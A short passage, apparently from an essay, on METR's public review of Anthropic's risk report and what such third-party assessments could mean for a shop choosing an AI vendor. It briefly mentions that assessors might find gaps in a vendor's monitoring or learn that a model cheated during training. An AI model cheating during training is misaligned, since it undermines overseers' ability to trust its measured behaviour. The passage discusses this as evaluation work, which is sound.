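METR has nevertheless disagreed with Anthropic in public. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but says it is plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. This is some evidence of independent judgement, though it doesn't give METR the power to make Anthropic act on its findings.

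For the shop, such reports could be a better reference than a vendor's advertising. An assessor might find gaps in a vendor's monitoring, or learn that a model cheated during training. But none of these assessors is testing how a model handles cracked kettles, so the shop still has to collect that evidence itself.
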